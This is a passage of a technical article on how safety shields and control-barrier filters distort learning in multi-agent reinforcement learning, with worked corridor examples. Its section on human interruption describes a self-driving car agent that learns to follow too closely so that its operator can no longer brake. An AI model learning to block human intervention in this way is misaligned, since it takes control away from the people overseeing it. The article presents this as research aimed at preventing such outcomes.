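# How shield interventions distort learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning

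## Shields and teams of learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that brought more reward. When the agent controls a physical robot, some of the errors are collisions. A penalty for colliding does not prevent them, because the agent has to collide before it can learn from the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed a shield, a program between the agent and its environment that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding to teams of agents that learn at the same time in the same space.

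When a shield replaces one agent's action, the next state and the rewards can change for every agent in the team, so the teammates learn from a combination of actions that the team never chose.

### Learning alone and learning in a team

At each time step, an agent observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ is the learning tuple. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for picking actions, often a probability for each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on.

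Q-learning, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out together with its team versions, improves its estimates of the best attainable Q-values after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. A shield affects learning through the entries of the tuple. The reward and the next state follow from the executed action, which is the one that reached the environment, but the agent's policy chose the proposed action. Whoever implements the learner must decide which of the two to record as $a$.

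Actor-critic methods train an explicit policy (the actor) alongside a critic, a learned function that estimates the future reward of a state or of an action in a state. Training makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. Many of these methods are on-policy, meaning that they update the policy only from actions the current policy chose. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can also learn from other actions, including those in a replay buffer of old tuples. The difference matters under a shield because when the shield replaces a proposed action, the agent executes an action that the current policy did not choose.

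The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It consists of $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R^i$ for each agent, and a discount factor. Both the transitions and each agent's reward depend on the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the actions that all agents take at the same step.

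ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate their shields with a corridor of six cells. A blue robot stands in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. A robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and −1 for a collision, and rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$). In a pair such as (stay, left), the blue robot's action comes first.

The corridor also shows why learning in a team is hard even without a shield. If the orange robot moves left with probability $p$ and the blue robot stays where it is, the blue robot's expected reward for that step is $-p$. Early in training, the orange robot may pick among its three moves at random, which makes the expected reward for staying $-1/3$. Later it may have learned to head right for cell 6, and the expected reward for staying is then $0$. The blue robot's learning problem has changed even though the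 corridor is the same. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary; *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also uses the name "moving target problem".

How much of this an agent can sort out depends on what it observes. An independent learner learns the value of its own actions only and treats its teammates as part of the environment. What it estimates is an average over whatever the teammate happened to do:

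$$Q_1(s,a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\; Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

The estimate therefore changes when the teammate's policy $\pi_2$ changes. A joint-action learner sees all agents' actions and learns the value of each combination, so it can record a cost of 1 for (stay, left) and no cost for (stay, right). It no longer averages over the teammate's current action, but the values of later states still depend on how the teammate will behave in them.

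Q-learning converges under mild conditions for a single agent, but the proof assumes an environment with fixed rules. Amato calls it an open question which assumptions would guarantee convergence when every agent runs Q-learning independently, while independent learners that adjust an explicit policy do reach a local optimum under mild assumptions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that independent learning still often works acceptably in practice. Poor learning in a shielded team is therefore not enough to show that the shield is at fault. Some of the difficulty would exist without the shield, and only a comparison with an unshielded or differently shielded team can isolate the shield's effect.

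Teams most commonly use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a central critic $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ may use the full state and every agent's action. In operation, the critic is no longer used, and each agent acts only on its own observation $o_i$. With a shield, the actions given to the critic could be either the joint action the team proposed or the one the environment received.

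### From a safety rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues start from a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators such as "always" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. In their example, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The method also needs a coarse model of the environment, which in this case specifies that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn about.

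A program combines rule and model into a safety game between the agent and an adversarial environment. The agent wins if play never enters an unsafe state. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such a game backwards:

1. Collect all unsafe states in a set.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads into the set.
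3. Repeat until the set stops growing.

The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions certain to keep the system inside it. In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would do no harm in the next second, but three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise the level to 100.

For the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues need only the signed distance $d$ between the robots, which is $-1$ when blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4. Their rule forbids $d = 0$. At $d = -1$ it also forbids (stay, left), (right, stay) and (right, left), the last because the robots would pass through each other. At $d = 1$ it forbids the mirror images of these moves. The rule does not list (right, left) for robots with an empty cell between them, but solving the game also excludes it there, because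 both robots would enter the middle cell.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, and requiring safety in the worst case can be too strict to be useful. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that relaxes this requirement. For each action in each state, the tool computes the probability that the agent will break the rule even if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits actions whose risk is below a threshold set by the user.

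Robots that take continuous commands, such as a velocity, do not fit directly into a finite game. A control barrier function (CBF) does the same job with a formula. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative in the safe region. For two disc-shaped robots of radius $r$ at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use

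$$h_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert - (2r + \rho),$$

the gap between the robots less a safety margin $\rho$. Only commands that satisfy $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$ may pass, where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. In other words, $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, robots that have half a metre left may approach each other at half a metre per second; with ten centimetres left they may close at ten centimetres per second, and at zero not at all. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there.

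Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the proposal $u^{\text{raw}}$. It solves a small optimization problem, a quadratic program, at every step:

$$\min_u \; \tfrac12 \lVert u - u^{\text{raw}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_c^\top u \ge b_c \;\text{ for every constraint } c$$

Each constraint $c$ is the CBF condition for one pair of robots or for one robot and an obstacle. Such a shield is usually called a safety filter. The guarantee weakens when the robots command accelerations instead of velocities, because a robot already moving towards an obstacle may have no acceleration that satisfies the constraints. In such cases, Gadipudi and colleagues let the filter violate a constraint and incur a penalty.

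### Replacing, projecting and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts shields by how they prevent unsafe actions. Under action replacement, the shield substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the agent's unsafe proposal, such as a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller that brakes. Under action projection, it substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, as the CBF filter does. Under action masking, the agent receives the set of safe actions in advance and can choose only from it.

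With replacement and projection, the shield can override a proposed action, meaning that it executes a different action from the one the policy chose. The method also affects which actions appear in the training data. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries actions on that edge far more often than it would under its policy alone. A fail-safe controller concentrates experience on a single action. In both cases, many different proposals can lead to the same executed action, which is called action aliasing.

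Masking avoids the gap, but it requires a program to identify the safe actions in advance, and in a team these depend on what the other agents are about to do. In the corridor, (left, left) and (right, right) are both safe because the robots move in step. If the robots choose separately, though, a mask has to be safe for every combination of actions it allows. A mask that lets blue stay or go left and lets orange stay or go right is safe, but it rules out both (left, left) and (right, right). A shield that inspects the joint action after the robots choose can allow both.

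### One shield or several

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call a single shield that checks the whole joint action a centralized shield. The computation needed to build one grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the space among several shields, each responsible for the agents currently in its part. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. If the orange robot tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3, it would pass from one shield to the other. The shield for cells 1 to 3 blocks the move while the blue robot stays in cell 3, and a coordination step then keeps the orange robot in place, even if the shield for cells 4 to 6 has allowed it to leave.

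Safety filters can also be central or split among the robots. A central filter needs every robot's state and proposed command, and it has one constraint per pair of robots, or 190 for 20 robots. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per solution for a team of that size, a third of the time available per control step. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, instead give each robot its own small optimization problem. They divide responsibility for avoiding a collision in proportion to the robots' maximum accelerations, so the more agile robot of a pair has to do more to avoid it.

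### Whose action the shield changes

In the corridor example, the blue robot proposes to stay and the orange robot proposes to move left. The centralized shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay) and gives the orange robot an override penalty of 1, a negative reward for an agent whose action the shield replaced. This penalty is added to the environment's reward for the executed joint action.

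The shield follows two rules of minimal interference. It changes a joint action only if that action violates the safety specification, and it then picks a safe joint action that changes as few of the agents' actions as possible. Sending the blue robot left would also have satisfied both rules, since (left, left) is safe and differs from the proposal in only one action. The blue robot would then have received the penalty. The rules do not favour either correction, so the orange robot is penalised because of how the shield breaks ties.

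A central CBF filter minimizes the total squared correction rather than the number of corrected agents. When the constraint between two robots is the only one that binds, the filter shifts both commands by the same amount in opposite directions, even if one robot was standing still and the other was driving toward it. A designer who penalizes every corrected agent would then penalize both robots.

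The blue robot proposed to stay and did stay. Without the shield, it would have received a penalty of 1 for this choice. With the shield, it received no penalty, and its learning tuple does not record why. The shield made the orange robot execute a different action from the one it proposed. What do teammates learn from such an override? Which of the two actions should the orange robot's tuple contain, and which robot, if any, should be penalised? If the shield is later switched off, so that (stay, left) again ends in a collision, how much of the team's safe behaviour remains?

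## What teammates learn from an override: the mathematical results

The effect of an override on a teammate follows from the definition of the Markov game once the shield becomes part of the game. A shield that checks joint actions is a function $\phi$. It takes the state $s$ and the proposed joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and returns the joint action $\phi(s,a)$ that the environment receives. Proposing $a$ therefore brings the next states and rewards that belong to $\phi(s,a)$:

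$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad R^i_\phi(s,a) = R^i(s, \phi(s,a))$$

Here $P$ is the transition function of the original game. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction for one agent, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for two competing robots. In the two-robot game, each robot has its own filter, which takes only the state and that robot's proposed action as input. A joint shield's effect on the blue robot's action can also depend on what the orange robot proposes at the same step.

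An independent learner knows only its own proposal $a_1$. The transitions and rewards it experiences are averages over whatever its teammates proposed, written $a_{-1}$:

$$P^1_\phi(s' \mid s,a_1) = \sum_{a_{-1}} \pi_{-1}(a_{-1} \mid s)\; P\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a_1,a_{-1})\big)$$

$$R^1_\phi(s,a_1) = \sum_{a_{-1}} \pi_{-1}(a_{-1} \mid s)\; R^1\big(s, \phi(s,a_1,a_{-1})\big)$$

The teammates' policies $\pi_{-1}$ would appear in these sums without a shield too, which is the moving target problem again. To isolate the shield's part, let $q$ be the probability that the teammates propose something which, together with $a_1$, triggers an override. The first sum then splits in two:

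$$P^1_\phi = (1-q)\,P_{\text{free}} + q\,P_{\text{corr}}$$

$P_{\text{free}}$ is the average outcome of steps the shield leaves alone, and $P_{\text{corr}}$ is the average outcome of steps it corrects. The reward splits in the same way. Suppose a teammate learns to provoke fewer overrides, which changes the override probability $q$ by $\Delta q$ but leaves both averages the same. The first agent's transition function then changes by $\Delta q\,(P_{\text{corr}} - P_{\text{free}})$, even though the environment and the shield are unchanged. For a given $\Delta q$, the size of this effect depends on how much corrected steps differ from uncorrected ones, which in turn depends on whose action the shield corrects.

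Oh and colleagues prove that if an algorithm converges for a single agent in a fixed environment, it also converges with a fixed filter in place. They assume, among other things, that transitions and rewards do not change over time. A team meets these assumptions if one central program chooses every robot's action, because the program acts as a single agent choosing a joint action, but an independent learner does not meet them while its teammates are still learning.

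### The corridor, worked through

The calculation here of what the robots in ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' corridor would learn from an override is original. It uses their cells, rewards and safety rule, but they do not make this calculation themselves.

The blue robot is in cell 3 and proposes to move right. The orange robot is in cell 4 and proposes left with probability $p = 0.4$ and right otherwise. If both propose right, blue reaches cell 4. If orange proposes left, the robots would collide as they tried to swap cells. Without a shield, blue reaches cell 4 with probability 0.6 and collides with probability 0.4, for an expected immediate reward of −0.4.

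A shield has to replace (right, left), and minimal interference requires it to change only one robot's action. Its only options are to reverse the orange robot, which gives (right, right), or the blue robot, which gives (left, left). Telling either robot to stay would not help, because the other would run into it.

| What happens to (right, left) | Blue's result for "right", $p = 0.4$ | Blue's result for "right", $p = 0.1$ |
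|---|---|---|
| No shield | cell 4: 0.6; collision: 0.4 | cell 4: 0.9; collision: 0.1 |
| Shield turns orange round | cell 4: 1 | cell 4: 1 |
| Shield turns blue round | cell 4: 0.6; cell 2: 0.4 | cell 4: 0.9; cell 2: 0.1 |

If the shield turns orange round, blue learns that "right" always works. Corrected and uncorrected steps end in the same state, with blue in cell 4 and orange in cell 5, so $P_{\text{corr}} = P_{\text{free}}$ and orange's policy has no influence on what blue learns about this move. Blue no longer faces a moving target, but it also gets no sign that the move depended on orange's cooperation. If the shield turns blue round, "right" sometimes takes blue left. How often this happens depends on $p$, so when orange changes from $p = 0.4$ to $p = 0.1$, blue has to relearn what its own action does.

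The same holds for the orange robot with the roles reversed. Suppose blue always proposes right. If the shield corrects orange, "left" and "right" both take orange to cell 5, so it cannot tell them apart by their results. If the shield corrects blue, orange's "left" always takes it to cell 3. In either case, the robot that the tie-break leaves uncorrected makes the move it proposed.

The reward also depends on the tie-break. Suppose both robots start one cell further left, with blue in cell 2 and orange in cell 3, and the shield turns blue round when they conflict. When blue proposes right and orange proposes left, the shield sends blue to cell 1, where it collects 10. The expected immediate reward for proposing right is therefore $10p$, which is 4 at $p = 0.4$ and 1 at $p = 0.1$. If blue's learning tuple contains the proposed action, blue credits moving right with a reward it earned by moving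 left. This credit shrinks as orange becomes less likely to propose left.

These figures cover only one step and leave out override penalties, but they show that a robot can learn different things about the same proposal from two shields, even when both satisfy the safety rule and interfere minimally.

### When people interrupt the agents

The closest general theorems concern human operators. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) examines what a team learns when people sometimes take control of one of its members.

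Their example has two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car receives a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a negative reward for being too close to the vehicle in front. Without human intervention, the cars learn to drive fast with a large gap between them. But Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He refrains only when Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Although Bob never touches his controls, his car learns to follow too closely, because the penalty for a short gap is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. Adam then cannot brake even when snow makes it necessary.

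In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong introduced safe interruptibility for a single agent, which requires the agent to learn a policy that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve the problem, because Bob's car also learns from interruptions to Adam's. The single-agent definition also relies on an optimal policy, but in a team, the optimal policy for one agent depends on the others' policies.

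They therefore define the property by what an agent learns from a single step. Each agent has an interruption scheme with three parts. An initiation function $I$ takes an observation, such as the state of a stop button, and returns 1 if an interruption is called for. An interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ prescribes what the agent does when the operator interrupts it. A number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys at time $t$ when $I = 1$. A system of $m$ agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$:

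1. Some sequence $\theta_t$ that tends to 1 still lets the team try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
2. For every agent $i$, the distribution of the next Q-table does not depend on $\theta$, given all current Q-tables, the state and the action that the agent's table records:

$$\Pr\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta\big) = \Pr\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t\big)$$

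Condition 2 requires an agent to learn the same thing from a given experience whether or not interruptions are possible, but it does not restrict how often the agent has that experience. El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that interruptions can make some updates more frequent than others, and that this may make a team with several equilibria more likely to reach one than another. An equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

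Condition 1 makes learning slow. It provably holds if, for example, agents pick a random action with probability $\epsilon_t = c/\log t$ while $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants no larger than 1. With both constants at 1, the agents still explore on 7% of steps after a million steps. These rates are for the worst case, in which operators try to interrupt every agent at every step. According to the paper, faster rates should be enough in practice.

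### Joint-action learners pass, independent learners fail

The proof for joint-action learners relies on the environment computing the reward and next state from only the state and the joint action it receives. An interruption can change the joint action, but not what follows from it. Once the learning tuple contains the full executed joint action, $\theta$ therefore provides no further information about the reward or next state. The update is then independent of $\theta$ as long as the learning rule does not reintroduce that dependence, a requirement that El Mhamdi and colleagues call neutrality. Q-learning meets this requirement, but the related method SARSA does not, because its tuple also contains the next action the agent actually takes, which an interruption may have determined.

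The same argument partly covers a shield. A joint-action learner that records (right, right) after the shield has turned orange around learns something true about (right, right), whatever the robots proposed. But a strict shield violates condition 1, which requires $\theta_t$ to stay below 1 so that the team sometimes carries out the joint action an operator would have prevented. Because the shield always blocks (right, left), the learner never updates its table entry for that collision, and the entry keeps its initial value. The learner's estimates for permitted joint actions are still sound.

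Independent learners fail condition 2 as well, and El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game that has one state and no future. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. An interruption forces A to play 0 and B to play 1. Each interruption takes effect with probability $\theta$, independently of the other. Suppose B's estimates currently favour 1, and A plays 0. A is rewarded only if B also plays 0. For that, B must escape interruption, which has probability $1-\theta$, and must then explore and happen to pick 0, which has probability $\epsilon/2$. A's chance of a reward is

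$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-\theta).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this is 0.10 without interruptions, 0.05 at $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $\theta = 0.9$. A makes the same choice in the same game each time, but its table has no column for B's action, so the change directly alters A's estimate for playing 0.

That proves the theorem, which only needs some dependence on $\theta$. The same example shows that the harm can be practical. With $\theta$ fixed at 0.9 and $\epsilon$ at 0.2, B plays 1 at least 90% of the time whatever it prefers, so A learns to prefer 1. A plays 0 at least 90% of the time, so B learns to prefer 0. If the interruptions then stop, A plays 1 and B plays 0, because each has adapted to what the operator made the other do. Apart from occasional exploratory moves, they earn nothing until they have relearned.

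A shielded team has the same weakness. In the corridor, orange's policy and the shield's tie-break together correspond to $\theta$. An independent learner includes the effects of both in the value of its own action and cannot separate them.

### Deleting the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues also offer a fix for independent learners. At the end of each step, every agent receives a signal indicating whether anyone in the team was interrupted. If so, all agents discard the step.

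Deleting every step in which either agent was interrupted works in the matching game, because B plays 0 on the remaining steps with probability $\epsilon/2 = 0.10$ whatever the value of $\theta$. But it can discard most of the data. If two agents each escape interruption independently with probability 0.1, only about one step in a hundred remains. The paper proves the general case in a lemma, which shows that in the remaining steps, the probabilities of each reward and next state, given an agent's own action, are the same as if no agent were ever interrupted. The paper's exploration result still holds after the deletions, so both conditions are met.

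The lemma relies on the definition of an interruption, in which an observation and a coin toss with probability $\theta_t$ decide whether an agent obeys its operator, regardless of the actions the agents would otherwise have chosen. Discarding interrupted steps therefore removes all combinations of actions in equal proportion, so the remaining steps are a fair sample of how the teammates behave.

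Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that removing interrupted histories was likely to introduce a bias, and cited a short example, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. In it, a single agent chooses between action $b$, worth $\gamma/2$, and action $a$, worth $\gamma/3$. Action $a$ leads by chance to a state where an operator always interrupts the agent. If the learner deletes every episode that reaches this state, only the better outcomes of $a$ remain, and its estimated value rises to $2\gamma/3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner values $a$ at 0.60 and $b$ at 0.45, although $a$ is really worth 0.30. It therefore picks the worse action, which also leads to more interruptions, and more data does not correct the error. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite the example in their appendix and show that their definition of an interruption excludes it.

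A shield does not meet that definition, because it overrides a step based on what the agents proposed. Deleting the overridden steps leaves exactly those in which the proposals were safe together, so an agent that learns from them estimates only $P_{\text{free}}$.

In the corridor example, blue is in cell 3 and proposes right, while orange proposes left 40% of the time. Deletion removes every step in which orange proposed left. In the remaining steps, orange proposed right and blue reached cell 4. "Right" therefore always succeeds in blue's data, although without the shield it would cause a collision on 40% of attempts. If orange proposed left 90% of the time, blue would have fewer steps to learn from but would reach the same estimate. Deletion also raises the estimated reward for "stay" to zero, when its expected reward without the shield is −0.4.

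Blue's estimate of 100% after deletion can also be wrong for the team with the shield running. If the tie-break turns blue round, "right" takes blue to cell 4 on only 60% of steps. The estimate is correct only if the shield always corrects orange, and in that case blue didn't need to delete anything. If blue always proposes right, every "left" from orange leads to an override, so deletion leaves orange with no data about "left".

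Reweighting the surviving steps cannot undo this, because none of them contains a collision. A shield could satisfy the lemma by deciding when to act from the robots' positions and a coin toss, ignoring their proposals. It would then allow some collisions, because the coin toss would sometimes keep it from acting. Acting every time the robots stood side by side would prevent those collisions, but deleting the overridden steps would then leave no data from the situations in which the robots most need to learn.

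### Cutting the link between teammates

If deletion fails, a designer can try to keep one agent's overrides from depending on another's proposals. The filters of Wu and colleagues do this by permitting an action only if it is safe whatever the opponent does. In the corridor, this rule lets the blue robot in cell 3 move only left and the orange robot in cell 4 move only right. Neither robot's movement then depends on the other's proposal, but, as with separate masks, the two can never travel in the same direction from those cells.

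*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a contract to recover some of the lost combinations. In its example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team gets the highest reward from (1, 0). Separate permissions would allow each agent only 0. Under the contract, agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, so agent 1 may choose 1. Before learning begins, a program certifies all the commitments together and turns them into a list of permitted actions for each agent.

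During training, a selection algorithm switches among certified contracts to find the one with the highest team reward. An agent's permitted actions depend on the current contract but not on what its teammates propose at that step. A switch therefore changes both the agent's own options and its teammates' behaviour, so an agent that learns values only for its own actions would still face an environment that changes whenever the contract does.

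*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) keeps the shields but changes the order of training. It defines agent $i$ as dependent on agent $j$ if a change in $j$'s policy can alter the probability of anything $i$ observes. If these dependencies contain no cycle, the method first trains an agent that depends on no other, freezes its policy, and then trains agents that depend only on those already trained. The paper proves that each agent's observations during training have the same distribution as they will have once the whole team is trained. The method suits a line of cars, since each car has to respond to the one in front. The resulting policies may not be best for the team, because each agent minimizes its own cost.

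The corridor contains a cycle because each robot's results depend on the other's proposals. A tie-break with a fixed priority would remove most of it. If the shield always corrects orange, blue carries out every move it proposes as long as orange has room to give way. A blue robot that observes only its own cell could then train first, and orange could learn to work around it. This stops working when orange reaches cell 6 and has nowhere left to go. It also has the drawback shown in the table, which is that blue trains on dependable data but learns that it never has to look out for orange.

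### Neural networks and partial observation

El Mhamdi and colleagues' theorems all assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, agents that see the whole state, and a table with one entry for each state and action. Most current multi-robot systems satisfy few of these assumptions.

Condition 2 doesn't need to account for how often each update happens because updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so if interruptions keep pushing a robot into the same few states, the updates from those states also change its estimates elsewhere. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a network may overfit to such states and leave the case to future work. They suggest replaying experiences more often when they come from agents that have not been interrupted for a long time. For a shield, that remedy would need the same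 scrutiny as deletion, because long stretches without an override are also stretches in which the teammates' proposals happened to be compatible.

The gap remains in later work. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a softer shield that multiplies each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose blue is equally likely to choose left or right, and the shield's safety probabilities are 1 for left and 0.6 for right. Blue then chooses right with probability $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. Unsafe combinations can therefore still occur, and the agents can learn from them. Chatterji and Acar state that, given perfect safety information, their shielded Q-learning converges to an optimal safe policy with tables or linear approximations. They call global convergence with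 neural networks unsolved. The convergence result they build on is for one learner in a fixed environment, so even their claim about tables is hard to rely on while teammates are still changing their policies. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues say that a full analysis of how shielding affects convergence is outside the scope of their paper.

Partial observation adds an error that no amount of training removes. Gadipudi and colleagues derive it for a central CBF filter when the constraint between two robots is the only one that binds. Let $n$ be the unit vector that points from robot $j$ to robot $i$, let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be the velocities the robots propose, and let $h$ and $\alpha$ be the barrier value and constant of the CBF condition. The filter then gives robot $i$ the velocity

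$$y_i = r_i - \tfrac12\big(\alpha h + n^\top r_i - n^\top r_j\big)\,n.$$

Robot $i$'s command depends on its neighbour's proposal, $r_j$. Suppose $h$ is 0.1 metres, $\alpha$ is 1 per second, and robot $i$ proposes to drive straight at its neighbour at 1 metre per second. If the neighbour proposes to stand still, the filter slows robot $i$ to 0.55 metres per second and pushes the neighbour backwards. If the neighbour proposes to approach at 1 metre per second, the filter slows robot $i$ to 0.05 metres per second. Robot $i$'s position and proposal are the same in both cases, but it moves eleven times as fast in the first.

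A robot that cannot observe what its neighbour intends has no way to predict which of these it will get. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that any policy based on robot $i$'s observation $o_i$ alone must miss the filter's output by a mean squared error of at least

$$\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Var}\big(n^\top r_j \mid o_i\big).$$

If the neighbour approaches with probability 0.4 and otherwise stands still, the variance is 0.24 and the smallest possible error is 0.06, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.24 metres per second. The bound limits how closely a robot can reproduce the filter's commands, but it does not rule out safe driving, since the robot can always keep a larger distance than the filter would have required.

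## Recording the proposed or the executed action: what is proved

After the shield overrides an action, the learning tuple can record either the proposed action or the executed one. The agent learns about an environment that includes the shield if the tuple records the proposed action, and about the underlying environment if it records the executed one.

### Four ways to record an overridden step

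In the earlier example, blue, in cell 2, proposes right, orange, in cell 3, proposes left, and the shield sends blue left to collect 10 in cell 1. Let $a$ be blue's proposed action, $\tilde a$ its executed action, and $s$ and $s'$ the robots' positions before and after the step. Krasowski and colleagues list four learning tuples for such a step. In all of them, the next state and the environment's reward $r$ result from the executed action.

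| Tuple | Formula | Blue's record, with an override penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $(s, a, r, s')$ | $(s, \text{right}, 10, s')$ |
| Adaption penalty | $(s, a, r + r_{\text{penalty}}, s')$ | $(s, \text{right}, 9, s')$ |
| Safe action | $(s, \tilde a, r, s')$ | $(s, \text{left}, 10, s')$ |
| Both | the penalty tuple and the safe action tuple | $(s, \text{right}, 9, s')$ and $(s, \text{left}, 10, s')$ |

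If the shield does not change the proposed action, all four records are the same. Under projection, the penalty can grow with the distance between $a$ and $\tilde a$. Masking over a finite list of actions lets the agent propose only safe actions, so the naive and safe action tuples never differ. The continuous masking that Krasowski and colleagues propose instead rescales every action into the safe range. A proposal of 0.6 might become 0.3 even though 0.6 was safe, and a learner that recorded 0.3 would mislabel nearly every step.

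The naive tuple assigns the reward of 10 to "right". This is wrong about the corridor itself, but it correctly describes what happens when blue *proposes* right in that situation. The safe action tuple assigns the reward to "left", which is correct for the corridor with or without a shield.

### Why on-policy learners need the proposal

Q-learning can use the safe action tuple without correction. To update its estimate for "left", it needs a sample of what follows when blue moves left, regardless of whether the policy or the shield picked the move.

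On-policy methods estimate how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ from the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)\big].$$

$J$ is the expected return, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ minus the policy's average in that state. The score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in parameter space that makes $a$ more probable. The formula averages over actions drawn from $\pi_\theta$. The score averages to zero over these actions, so if the critic overestimates or underestimates every advantage in a state by the same amount, the error cancels.

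Recording executed actions breaks this cancellation. In an invented example, a robot proposes left, stay and right with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the shield replaces every "right" with "left". Every outcome brings the same reward of −1, so the true gradient is zero. But the robot executes "left" 70% of the time and never executes "right". If the policy has one adjustable preference per action and a softmax converts these preferences into probabilities, the average score is +0.4 for left and −0.4 for right. Multiplied by the reward of −1, the update lowers the preference for left and raises the preference for right, the move the shield blocks. With a reward of +1, it would do the opposite.

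A critic that had learned the value of −1 exactly would remove the effect, because every advantage would then be zero. Any error in the critic restores the effect. If the tuple records the proposed actions instead, such an error adds noise but no bias.

Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the safe action tuple only for off-policy methods. *FAITH* (2026), which trains humanoid and other high-dimensional robots under a learned safety filter, is consistent with this recommendation. It updates the task policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy method that compares an action's probability under the new and old policies. *FAITH* computes these probabilities for the proposed actions, while the returns come from the filtered motion.

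### Scoring the proposal and valuing the result

The actor and the critic do not have to use the same action. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, prove that the following gradient is unbiased when a filter projects proposals onto a safe set:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s,\tilde a)\big]$$

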